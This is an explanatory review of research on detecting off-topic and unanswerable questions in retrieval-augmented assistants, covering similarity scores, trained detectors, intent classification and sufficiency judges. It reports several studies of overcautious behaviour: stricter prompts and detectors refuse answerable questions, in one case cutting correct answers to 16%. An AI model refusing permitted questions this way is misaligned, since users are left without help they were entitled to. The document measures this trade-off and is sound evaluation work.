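Unlike a threshold picked by eye, the test lets the operator choose the false-refusal rate in advance, provided the reference questions resemble the answerable questions users will ask. The rate is only approximate in small samples. In the example above, the formula flags a new question if at most five of the 99 reference questions score higher. An inside question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the formula flags it 6% of the time rather than 5%. A more cautious convention also counts the new question among the high scorers, and would give p = 0.03.

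Random variation in the reference sample matters more. If the threshold is set for a 5% false-refusal rate using 100 reference questions, the true rate could easily be 3% or 9%. Li and colleagues compared samples of 100, 300 and 500 questions and found almost no change in AUROC. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so their comparison doesn't show that 100 questions are enough to set one.

Most operators do not have a set of verified answerable questions, especially before launch, so Li and colleagues have GPT-3.5 write synthetic questions to use as the reference set. The prompt asks the model to act as a professor writing quiz questions for medical students, using only the one chunk of text it is given. The model also writes an answer to each question, which is meant to ensure that the question can be answered from the text.

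The guarantee on false refusals no longer holds, because real users may not write like a professor. Synthetic questions also tend to be too simple, because each one comes from a single chunk and a real question may require several.

### Tests on medical questions

Li and colleagues tested these scores on two knowledge bases: 18 English medical textbooks and a collection of abstracts of biomedical papers from PubMed. For the textbooks, the inside questions came from US medical licensing exams. For PubMed, they came from PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research findings. Li and colleagues took the outside questions from other datasets and treated every question in them as outside, without checking each one.

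The far questions came from the general collections TruthfulQA (with its health questions removed), WikiQA and CommonsenseQA. The near ones came from other medical exams and research datasets. In each of ten runs, the team drew 300 questions from inside the domain and 300 from outside it. It used the Contriever embedding model, with *k* = 32 for the scores that combine several passages.

| Outside questions | Textbooks, maximum similarity | Textbooks, energy | PubMed, maximum similarity | PubMed, energy |
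|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU medical questions (near) | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams (near) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.829 | 0.744 |
| BioASQ, biomedical research (near) | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| PubMedQA (near) | 0.962 | 0.957 | Inside | Inside |
| TruthfulQA (far) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| WikiQA (far) | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| CommonsenseQA (far) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

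These AUROCs are nearly perfect for far questions. On PubMed, maximum similarity scores above 0.99 on all three far sets but only 0.66 to 0.83 on the near ones. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of inside questions, it catches 99.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, 48% of those from each of the two medical exam sets, and 17% of those from BioASQ. (The paper describes this measure as something closer to precision, but its error rates fit only if the measure is recall.) A detector can therefore stop almost every far question and still let through most medical questions that the knowledge base was not built to answer.

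Detection is probably harder with PubMed than with the textbooks because PubMed's abstracts cover so much of medicine that almost any medical question lies close to one of them. Operators therefore can't count on a larger knowledge base to make detection easier.

Energy was usually the best score on the textbooks and maximum similarity was usually the best on PubMed, so the researchers recommend choosing the score separately for each application. Energy and plain average similarity gave AUROCs within 0.002 of each other in every test, as expected if τ = 1 is high enough to make energy behave like an average.

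A fourth score, entropy, did much worse. It measures how evenly the retriever spreads weight over the nearest passages. On PubMed it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, even on far questions. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the entropy unchanged, so the score can't distinguish a question equally close to 32 passages from one equally far from all of them.

The synthetic reference questions worked well on PubMed, where detection rates barely changed. On the textbooks, they produced a higher threshold than the real exam questions did. With the energy score, this lowered recall on PubMedQA from 73% to 44%, and the reported error rates imply that false refusals fell from 5% to about 2%. An operator who relied on synthetic questions for the textbooks would have a more permissive detector than intended and might not notice.

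#### Alternatives to similarity scores

The team also compared its test with five standard outlier detectors fitted to the embeddings of 300 synthetic questions. Energy did better on all seven outside datasets. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.927 on PubMedQA but only 0.718 on the more remote questions in CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues suggest that 300 examples were too few to model the distribution of embeddings in so many dimensions.

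They credit this result to goodness-of-fit testing, but the advantage must come from the energy score. Converting a score to a p-value can hardly change the AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of questions the same, apart from ties. The energy score compares questions with the passages themselves, while the outlier detectors compare them with other questions.

Prompting language models to rate relevance from 0 to 1 worked poorly. On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.16 and GPT-4's had 0.21, so both ranked most pairs in the wrong order. On CommonsenseQA, both performed at chance. In one example, the question was what you are doing to children when you play games with them, and the retrieved passage was about violence at home and among young people. GPT-3.5 rated the passage 1, with the explanation that it discussed developmentally appropriate games, which it did not. Newer models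 would probably avoid such a crude error, so the result is weak evidence about them.

#### A good retriever can be a poor detector

Li and colleagues repeated the textbook experiment with six retrievers. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed search logs, produced the most accurate answers to the licensing exam questions. But it had the lowest AUROC for detecting outside questions, and it detected CommonsenseQA questions less well than PubMedQA questions.

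MedCPT was trained to tell medical texts apart, as a retriever for medical questions must. This training put little constraint on where it places questions about household objects in the embedding space. An operator who chooses an embedding model for its retrieval performance should therefore test it separately as an out-of-distribution detector, and may need a second model for detection.

#### Checking a batch instead of one question

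An operator can also compare a whole batch of recent questions with the reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in the two groups:

*t*<sub>KS</sub> = sup<sub>t</sub> |*F̂*<sub>reference</sub>(*t*) − *F̂*<sub>batch</sub>(*t*)|

Li and colleagues compared 50 questions known to be inside the domain with batches of 50 that mixed inside and outside questions. The test flagged every batch in which 30% of the questions came from CommonsenseQA. With MMLU medical questions, it flagged every batch only when their share reached 60%. A flag can warn the operator that users have begun asking about something the knowledge base doesn't cover, but it doesn't show which questions to decline.

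### A detector that learns from outside questions

The scores so far need only the knowledge base and some in-domain questions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also give their detector examples of out-of-domain questions. The detector works in four stages.

1. **Find the main directions in the knowledge base.** An embedding model turns each document into 768 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The team keeps the first 200 directions, or components.
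2. **Choose *m* of these components.** One method keeps the *m* with the most variance. The other projects known inside and outside questions onto each component and uses a t-test, which compares the gap between the two groups' averages with the spread within them. It keeps the *m* components with the lowest p-values.
3. **Project the new question.** If the rows of *P*<sub>m</sub> are the chosen components, the 768 numbers in *e* shrink to the *m* numbers in *e*′ = *e* *P*<sub>m</sub><sup>T</sup>.
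4. **Classify it.** A neighbourhood rule draws a ball, cube or box around the new question and takes a majority vote of the labelled training questions within it. If there are none, the rule flags the question as outside. Alternatively, a conventional classifier such as logistic regression learns a boundary between the two groups.

Choosing components by t-test gives quite different results from choosing them by variance. In one run, only four of the 19 components chosen by the t-test were among the 19 with the most variance. A direction that accounts for much of the variation among vaccine passages, such as the difference between side effects and eligibility, may be useless for telling vaccine questions from others.

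Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues list interpretability as a benefit of the detector because its components often correspond to themes. For example, the questions that score highest on the third component are about who can safely have the vaccine. Other components are harder to name. The team labels component 180 "Systemic Distrust & Irrelevant Queries", but its top questions include "How many vaccines are there?" and "Can I get the vax if I have fibromyalgia?" as well as "Are some religions false?" An operator could not use that component to explain a refusal to someone with fibromyalgia.

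### Accuracy and speed on clean data

The main tests covered 16 domains: the COVID-19 and substance-use knowledge bases, eight StackExchange forums on subjects such as chess and cooking, and six subjects from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. For each domain, the team labeled the domain's own questions as inside and an equal number from the other domains as outside, then trained on 90% of these questions and tested on the rest. Most of the outside questions were therefore far from the domain.

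The baselines included Mahalanobis distance, distance to the nearest inside questions, and ODIN, which adjusts a classifier's confidence to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This table gives accuracy for some of the detectors. The last column comes from a separate test on messages from 4chan users.

| Detector | COVID-19 | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO | 4chan messages |
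|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rule, t-test selection | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.876 | 0.761 |
| Logistic regression, variance selection | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.582 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.761 |
| Nearest inside questions | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.935 | 0.706 |
| ODIN | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.353 |

On clean data, the nearest-question baseline did about as well as any other method and beat the ball rule on three of the four sets. Principal components are therefore useful more for compactness than for accuracy. With them, the neighbourhood rules needed about 4 to 15 numbers per question instead of 768, although logistic regression still needed well over 100.

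Compactness saves little time at this scale. The neighbourhood rules took about 18 microseconds per question, logistic regression and the other trained classifiers 26, the nearest-question baseline 27, and Mahalanobis distance 684. GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds when used as a detector. Any of the local detectors could therefore check every question without users noticing, while a call to a language model of GPT-4o's speed would add an obvious delay.

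These times exclude the embedding step. A RAG system has to embed each question anyway, but the detector can reuse that embedding only if it uses the same embedding model as the retriever. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used one embedding model for their detection tests and another for retrieval in their RAG system.

### What happened with real hostile messages

The 4chan test used the 201 messages that the team had labelled by hand. Logistic regression with variance selection fell from 0.981 on the clean COVID-19 set to 0.582 on these messages, and ODIN fell to 0.353. The ball rule did better, at 0.761, but most of the messages were outside the domain, which favours any detector that flags nearly everything.

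The two figures for logistic regression appear to come from separately trained models. For the clean test, the outside examples used in training were questions from other domains. For the hostile messages, they were attacks written by GPT-4o, including brief statements in the style of 4chan. The model trained on these attacks separated vaccine questions from other GPT-4o attacks with an accuracy of 0.903. Its accuracy fell to 0.582 on real attacks, which shows that training on imitations did not teach it to detect them reliably.

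Logistic regression divides the whole space into inside and outside the domain, even in regions where it had no training examples, so it may classify a new kind of attack as inside. A neighbourhood rule flags any question in a region without training examples, which protects against new kinds of attack but makes the rule likely to refuse in-domain questions with unfamiliar wording.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that false refusals are common when inside questions are reworded. GPT-4o reworded 150 inside questions so that they shared as few words as possible with the originals. The ball rule flagged 77 of them, the box rule flagged 100, and logistic regression flagged 79. The overlapping-clouds detector from the first section flagged only 16, but it missed most outside questions.

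Several rules trained on GPT-4o's attacks used neighbourhoods with a radius or side length of 0.01, so small that they probably accepted little beyond near-copies of training questions. Such rules can score well on a test that contains only outside questions. One ball rule, trained with 4chan messages as the outside examples, correctly flagged 100% of GPT-4o's attacks. Only 0.2% of the attacks had any training question nearby, so the rule was flagging almost everything by default. It would also flag a legitimate question with unusual wording, such as one to a vaccine assistant about a sore arm.

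### What outside examples add

Training on outside examples can still help when the real outside questions resemble them. On a mixture of inside questions and GPT-4o attacks for the substance-use knowledge base, logistic regression with variance selection, which had trained on similar attacks, scored 0.922. The nearest-question baseline scored 0.771 and Mahalanobis distance 0.662. Many of the attacks were close to the subject, such as a question about the best way to hide marijuana use from the authorities. Distance alone does little to separate such questions from inside ones, but a classifier can learn the difference from examples.

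There is also a theoretical reason to want outside examples. To decide whether an input *x* is outside, it isn't enough to know that *x* is rare among inside inputs, since it may be even rarer among outside ones. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(*x*) = *p*(*x* | outside) / *p*(*x* | inside)

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that this ratio is the principled basis for detection, not just a fix for methods that flag low-probability inputs.

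A one-dimensional example shows what the ratio adds. Suppose each question is a single number, with inside questions following a normal distribution around 0 and outside ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based only on the inside distribution would flag numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC would be 0.855. A detector based on both distributions would use the ratio, which rises steadily as the number increases, and would reach 0.921. The first detector would score −3 as very foreign, while the second would score it as clearly inside, because that value is about 3,000 times as probable for an inside question as for an outside one.

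If the real outside questions lie around −2 instead of 2, the detector built without outside examples still has an AUROC of 0.855. The detector trained with such examples falls to 0.079, far worse than guessing, because it ranks most outside questions as more familiar than inside ones. With hundreds of dimensions, outside questions can differ from inside ones in many directions, and a set of examples covers only some of them.

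An operator can reduce this risk by collecting real outside questions after launch and retraining on them. This probably works best for requests that recur, such as job applications sent to a help desk, and worst against attackers who change their approach.

### Do these detectors measure the wrong thing?

A different team of Li and colleagues, whose 2025 critique appeared above in the example of a classifier confusing dogs with cats, argues that it is a mistake to use a classifier trained only on inside classes as an OOD detector. In their view, neither unusual features nor an uncertain prediction shows that an input is outside, so no adjustment to the scoring formula can fix such a detector.

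#### Features

Features that separate cats from trucks may not separate cats from dogs. To estimate how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of images from both inside and outside the domain, which gave it information that a real detector would lack. Even this "oracle" couldn't cleanly separate the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That seems too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, but the oracle's failures suggest that the features lack much of the information needed to tell these images apart.

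Even when the features contain the information, a detector may fail to use the right ones. The researchers chose the principal components that best separated inside from outside images, again using information from both. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best components for one outside dataset made detection worse on others. The t-test method of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues has the same problem, because it picks components using one collection of outside questions.

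#### Uncertainty

A classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary input. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects and could reasonably have several labels. Classifiers were less sure about these photos, and confidence scores barely separated them from out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs, and confidence scores did little better than chance at detecting images of striped textures.

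The critique's one language test used BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold on its confidence scores that accepted 95% of in-distribution examples also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. This result counts less against confidence scores than it seems to, because one of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so BART's high confidence there may have been justified. Much of the difference between SNLI and the training data may be what Arora, Huang and He call background.

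#### Proposed repairs

Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier can help, but the class can miss inputs that are closer to a known class than to its own training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A detector trained on generated attacks has the same problem with real ones.

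Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to have low confidence on a collection of outside examples. In tests, it improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the examples. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A vaccine assistant could have a similar problem if training on outside questions lowered its confidence on vaccine questions with slang or spelling mistakes.

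Estimating uncertainty about the model's parameters doesn't solve the problem either. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as inside data grows, even though outside inputs still exist, so it doesn't measure whether an input is outside. Larger models help, but slowly. The largest model tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult dataset, even with the oracle.

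Modelling the probability of inside data more accurately can make detection worse. When the team gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats every direction alike, the fit to the inside data got worse but detection improved. In the one-dimensional example above, the best detector of this type would place the centre of the inside distribution infinitely far to the left. This would describe the inside questions very badly, but it would rank every *x* in the right order.

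#### How far the critique reaches

The critique does not fully apply to the distance scores in a RAG system, because their embeddings usually come from a model trained on a wide range of text, not from a classifier that has seen only vaccine questions. A broadly trained model has probably learned what separates vaccines from soup, and the nearly perfect results on questions far from the knowledge base support this. MedCPT is an example of how narrower training can bring the problem back.

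The broader point does carry over, because a near question can closely resemble passages that don't answer it, as the storage question does.

The critique is less convincing about what to do instead. It recommends methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such estimates require some assumption about what that distribution looks like, and it concedes that representative outside examples are often unrealistic to expect. Until someone supplies that assumption, an imperfect distance score that catches requests for recipes is still useful, provided the operator doesn't also rely on it for questions about storage temperatures.

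In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the criticism in the title is limited to supervised classifiers instead of covering OOD detection methods in general. This narrower claim is closer to what most of the experiments support.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) seems to be the closest thing to a published reply to the critique, and it mostly agrees. It argues that performance on one benchmark was poor partly because the "outside" set mistakenly included a class on which the model had trained. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some apparent failures of detection are fixable faults in the data. The paper presents this result as complementary to the critique, and also supports the finding that a less faithful covariance matrix can improve detection. An operator considering Mahalanobis distance should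 therefore compare it with plain distance from the centre, which is simpler and may work better.

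## Questions that are on topic but cannot be answered

Distance scores catch almost every question that is far from the domain, such as one about soup, but Li and colleagues found that they miss many closer ones. An embedding mostly represents a text's topic, while whether a passage supports an answer depends on whether it contains one particular fact, which may take up only a few characters.

### Why a close match can lack the answer

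Suppose a parent asks the vaccine assistant, "How many micrograms of the Pfizer vaccine does a six-year-old get?" The closest passage in the knowledge base reads:

> Children aged 5 to 11 can have the Pfizer vaccine. They get a smaller dose than adults. The most common side effect is a sore arm.

The passage matches the question on the brand, the age group and even the subject of dosage, but it omits the dose. If the experts inserted "of 10 micrograms" after "dose", the passage would answer the question, yet its embedding would barely move because almost every word would stay the same. These similarities are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

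| Question | Closest passage | Similarity | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many micrograms does a six-year-old get? | Children's vaccine, without the dose | 0.84 | No |
| How many micrograms does a six-year-old get? | The same passage with the dose added | 0.85 | Yes |
| I keeled over after my last jab, can I still come? | Advice for people who faint after injections | 0.58 | Yes |

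Any threshold strict enough to reject the question in the first row also rejects the one in the third, so the assistant would refuse a question it could answer from the knowledge base.

This is hard to avoid because the embedding model usually processes each passage before anyone has asked a question. It has to summarise the whole passage and can't single out the detail one parent will need.

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2024) measured how well unanswerable questions match documents that don't answer them. The researchers generated questions that news articles raise but do not answer, then used five retrievers to search a collection of 2,000 articles for each question. Depending on the retriever, the source article ranked first for 46% to 56% of the questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%. They did not run answerable questions through the same search, so the figures don't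 show how far the two groups' scores overlap.

The team also trained a detector on separate embeddings of the question and the article. It did worse than every language model they tested, all of which read the question and the article together. The language models' greater size may explain some of the gap, but a gap would also be expected if separate embeddings lose the details that determine support.

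### Four reasons a question has no answer

| Reason | Example | Useful reply | Would a topic detector notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | How cold must a pharmacy keep the Pfizer vaccine? | The sources don't cover storage | No |
| False premise | How long does the microchip in the vaccine last? | There is no microchip | No |
| Underspecified question | When is my next one due? | Ask which vaccine the person had, and when | Sometimes, by accident |
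| Unknown or future fact | Will this vaccine work against next winter's variant? | Nobody knows yet | No |

The operator can add a document to supply a missing fact, but not to supply next winter's results, because they don't exist yet. A classifier that looks for words about the future would also flag answerable questions, such as "Will my arm be sore tomorrow?"

The assistant can answer the microchip question if it is allowed to reject the premise. A knowledge base written for hesitant people probably has a passage that denies the rumour, and in that case the close match is useful because it retrieves the correction. A false premise is harder to handle when no document mentions it. If someone asks why the government withdrew the vaccine in March, and no passage mentions a withdrawal, the assistant can say that it has no record of one, but it can't conclude from a few hundred passages that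 the withdrawal never happened.

A topic detector may flag "When is my next one due?" as off topic because the message contains so little information that its embedding is far from every passage. The assistant would then tell someone asking about their next vaccine dose that it discusses only vaccines, when it should have asked a clarifying question.

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024, a different team from ELOQ's) presents a testing framework, UAEval4RAG, with a broader scheme. It covers missing facts, false premises and underspecified requests, and adds three types: nonsense ("How do I turn purple into time?"), requests for something the system can't produce, such as a photo from a text-only assistant, and unsafe requests. It has no separate type for unknown or future facts. A topic detector should catch much of the nonsense,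 but it would catch few requests for photos of vaccines and few unsafe requests that stay on topic.

Unanswerable questions may be common. ELOQ cites earlier estimates that about 25% of naturally occurring questions contain a false assumption and more than half are ambiguous. The 25% figure comes from questions on Reddit, so the share at a vaccine service could be quite different.

### Held-out banking requests

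Researchers working on intent detection, which matches a request to one of a list of supported intents, met this problem before RAG assistants became common. Many tested detectors on CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant that covers 15 intents in each of ten domains and also includes out-of-scope requests. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) examined 100 of the out-of-scope requests. Only four concerned banking, and none concerned credit cards. A detector for a banking assistant could therefore do well on CLINC just by rejecting requests unrelated to banking.

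A harder test used CLINC's 15 banking intents, holding out five that resembled the other ten. For instance, the classifier learned to recognise questions about the amount of a bill, but questions about its due date counted as out of scope. It also learned to recognise reports of fraud, but not requests to freeze an account. Training used five examples of each supported intent and no out-of-scope examples. The classifier treated a request as out of scope if no supported intent had a probability above a set threshold.

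With RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, this method caught 97.0% of the remote requests but only 78.4% of the related ones. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each kind of request, but this probably didn't distort the comparison, because RoBERTa classified 83.8% of supported requests correctly in both tests. The published precision figures also imply that it wrongly flagged about 75 of the 500 supported requests each time, a false-refusal rate of about 15%.

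Tuning the threshold separately for each test matters more for the credit-card results than for banking. RoBERTa's recall was 96.7% on remote requests and 86.8% on related ones, a smaller gap than for banking. But its accuracy on supported requests was 64.5% in the related test, compared with 81.2% in the remote test. The stricter threshold caught more related requests, but it also led the model to refuse or misclassify more supported ones.

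Shared keywords explain only part of the confusion. When the researchers hid the five words most often shared by the most easily confused intents and ran the classifier again, most of the confusion remained. For example, hiding these words in a request about when a water bill was due left little beyond "what day" and "my water", yet RoBERTa still assigned the request to the intent for the bill's amount, with a confidence of 0.84.

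#### What DROID changed

Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, changed both the embeddings and the training. Their detector joins a general-purpose embedding to one from a model that they adapted with unlabelled text from the target domain. It also trains on outside examples. Some of these are general-knowledge questions. The team creates the rest by mixing the embeddings of two supported requests with different intents:

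*h*<sub>outside</sub> = θ *h*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − θ) *h*<sub>b</sub>

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1. A mixture of "report fraud" and "change my PIN" lies between these two supported intents, where a request to freeze an account might fall.

The team tested DROID on BANKING77, a collection of banking requests with 77 intents, and held out some of the intents at random. With three quarters of the intents supported, DROID's F1 score on outside requests was 91.2, against 69.4 for the best older method in the comparison. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.)

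This score can't be compared with the 78.4% recall in the earlier study, because Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC's 1,200 out-of-scope test requests to the held-out banking ones and scored them together. With three quarters of the intents supported, only about 760 of the outside requests came from BANKING77. More than 60% therefore came from CLINC, and most of those were far from banking. The comparison with older methods also needs some caution, because the reported figures for one of them are identical on two different datasets.

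The adapted embedding seems to account for much of the improvement. When a quarter of the intents were supported, replacing it with an unadapted one cut F1 from 90.8 to 65.6 on supported requests and from 95.6 to 89.8 on requests outside those intents. An operator with thousands of old customer messages could try the same adaptation without labelling any of them.

Better intent detection does not ensure that the system can answer a question. "What dose do adults get?" and "What dose do children get?" could easily match the same supported intent, even if the knowledge base gives only the adult dose.

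### Tests in which the passage lacks the answer

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2018, tests systems directly on such questions. Crowdworkers read a paragraph and wrote questions that resembled answerable ones but that the paragraph did not answer. DROID also took its general-knowledge questions from SQuAD 2.0. These questions are near out-of-distribution when paired with their own paragraphs, but far out-of-distribution when asked of a bank's question-answering system.

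SQuAD 2.0 takes its paragraphs from Wikipedia, which is usually part of a language model's training data. A model may therefore answer a question from memory even when the paragraph does not contain the answer.

#### ELOQ

To reduce this problem, the ELOQ team used news articles from January to September 2024, most of them newer than the training data of the models tested. It generated unanswerable questions in four steps:

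1. A language model lists the main claims in an article.
2. The program hides a third of the claims, and the model guesses what they said without seeing the article. This continues with the other thirds, for several rounds.
3. The model removes any guess that the article supports.
4. The model writes a question about each remaining guess, then discards any question that the article answers.

One article about American football injuries led to a question about why the Minnesota Vikings chose Justin Jefferson in the first round of the draft. The article discusses Jefferson and the Vikings but not the draft.

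The full dataset has about 10,200 unanswerable questions and 9,050 answerable ones. Human annotators checked 216 and found that 94.9% had the correct label. "Unanswerable" means only that the paired article doesn't contain the answer, so another article in the collection still could.

The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions for which a model made clear that the article did not answer them.

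| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with two examples | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

The team credits the larger models' gains from the step-by-step prompt to reasoning. But that prompt also instructs the model to state when the article can't answer the question, and the plain prompt doesn't. That instruction alone might have produced much of the improvement. The results, all from models that are now old, cover only unanswerable questions, so they don't show how many answerable questions each prompt would cause a model to refuse.

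When the team asked models to detect unanswerable questions directly, it told them to check whether the question mentioned people, places, organisations or other entities absent from the article. This is a poor test for a missing fact, because a passage can mention pharmacies and the Pfizer vaccine, the only entities in the storage question, without giving a temperature.

Small classifiers trained on the language models' internal representations did better than direct prompting. With one of these classifiers, a 3-billion-parameter model roughly matched a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But the prompts used to generate the questions had asked for clear answerable questions and "intentionally confusing" unanswerable ones, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise writing style. An operator should test such a classifier on real questions before relying on it.

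#### UAEval4RAG

UAEval4RAG generates tests for any knowledge base an operator supplies. To write questions about missing facts, it extracts key phrases from the knowledge base, finds recent news about them, and has a language model write a question from each news article. It retrieves passages from the original knowledge base and keeps the question only if none of them answers it. For the other five types, a model writes a request from a randomly chosen passage and explains why it fits the type, and a second prompt checks the result. Three of the researchers reviewed samples for two knowledge bases and judged that 92% of the requests fit their type.

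The framework scores replies by whether they are acceptable for the type of request. If a request is underspecified, for example, the system may refuse, ask for clarification or cover several interpretations. The table below gives the percentage of acceptable replies on a knowledge base of Wikipedia passages for trivia questions.

| Type of request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
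| Missing fact | 81 | 95 | 77 |
| False premise | 81 | 94 | 74 |
| Nonsense | 46 | 79 | 51 |
| Unsafe | 58 | 76 | 54 |
| Unsupported format | 32 | 88 | 16 |
| Underspecified | 17 | 30 | 34 |

The models did badly on underspecified requests even though three kinds of reply would have been acceptable. If someone asks "Is a pet allowed?", retrieval may find the pet policy of one particular place, which looks like an answer. An assistant tuned only to detect missing facts would probably keep treating such results as answers.

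A more cautious prompt greatly improved replies to unanswerable requests, but the strictest prompt sharply reduced correct answers to answerable questions. On a knowledge base for questions that require several facts, the default prompt produced acceptable replies to 62% of unanswerable requests and correct answers to 49% of answerable questions. A more cautious prompt changed these figures to 86% and 44%. The strictest prompt gained only another 2 points on unanswerable requests and reduced correct answers to 16%.

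#### Questions with half an answer

The high scores on missing facts may partly reflect easy questions. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates harder ones by combining two to six passages, at least one of them from a recent outside source. For some of these questions the knowledge base contains none of the necessary passages, and for others it has relevant information but lacks at least one fact needed for a complete answer.

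In tests, RAG systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave acceptable replies to fewer than 30% of these questions, and did worse as the questions required combining more facts. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to treat missing facts as a solved problem.

Some of the replies that failed the test were still correct. Across the three systems, 12% to 19% matched the answer from the outside source, presumably because the model had learned the answer in training or could infer it. On UAEval4RAG's questions, the range was 26% to 39%.

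Partly supported questions are hard to handle with any detector that only accepts or rejects. The earlier passage answers only the first half of "Can my six-year-old have the Pfizer vaccine, and how many micrograms is it?" The best reply confirms that the child can have the vaccine and says that the sources don't give the dose.

### Judging whether the passages suffice

A system can have a language model read the retrieved passages alongside the question and judge whether they contain an answer, instead of measuring how close the passages are to the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context *C*, meaning the set of retrieved passages, as sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer *A*′ is plausible given the information in *C*.

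"Plausible" here means that *A*′ follows from the passages and is the right kind of answer, such as a place if someone asks where a person was born. It doesn't have to be true. The outdated passage on the number of vaccine doses is therefore sufficient, although it has zero relevance under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a correct answer. The weaker requirement makes the judgement usable, since the correct answer isn't known when a user asks.

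The definition also covers some ambiguous cases. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to establish his country, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A judge also may not fill gaps by guessing, so a passage that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born.

#### Accuracy

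Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand. Many had passages that were closely related to the question but insufficient to answer it. They then compared several judges.

| Judge | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for evaluation | No | 87.8% |
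| A model that tests whether the context entails the answer | Yes | 82.6% |
| A search for the answer's exact words | Yes | 80.9% |

The prompt has Gemini break the problem into smaller questions, including questions about hidden assumptions, and answer each one before giving a verdict. Its precision and recall were both 93.5%, which implies that it accepted four of the 53 insufficient contexts and rejected four of the 62 sufficient ones. With only 115 examples, its true accuracy on similar questions could be from about 87% to 96%.

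There is less evidence on false premises. The prompt mentions assumptions, but the team left out the false-premise questions when it used FreshQA, one of its main datasets.

#### Cost

A sufficiency judge has to read all the retrieved passages, up to 6,000 tokens (several thousand words) per question in the main experiments, and then write out its reasoning. Joren and colleagues don't report how long this took, but users would probably notice the delay, as they would with GPT-4o as a detector.

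FLAMe is cheaper but can process only a short context at once. The passages were therefore split into chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the whole context was counted as sufficient if FLAMe rated any chunk sufficient. This fails when the answer combines facts from two chunks, and each extra chunk adds another chance of a false positive. These problems would rarely arise for an assistant like VIRA, since about twenty of its 280-character answers would fit in one chunk. The published FLAMe prompt swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so it needs correcting before reuse.

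The researchers also tried to avoid a separate judge by training a small model, Mistral 7B, to say "I don't know". In 20% of the training examples, all with insufficient contexts, they replaced the answer with that phrase. After training, on one dataset of questions that require several facts, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

#### What a correct judgement leaves unsettled

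A sufficient context doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the hand-labelled questions with sufficient contexts, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong 14.3% of the time, GPT-4o 12.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.2%. Air Canada's chatbot may have made this kind of mistake, because it linked to the correct rule.

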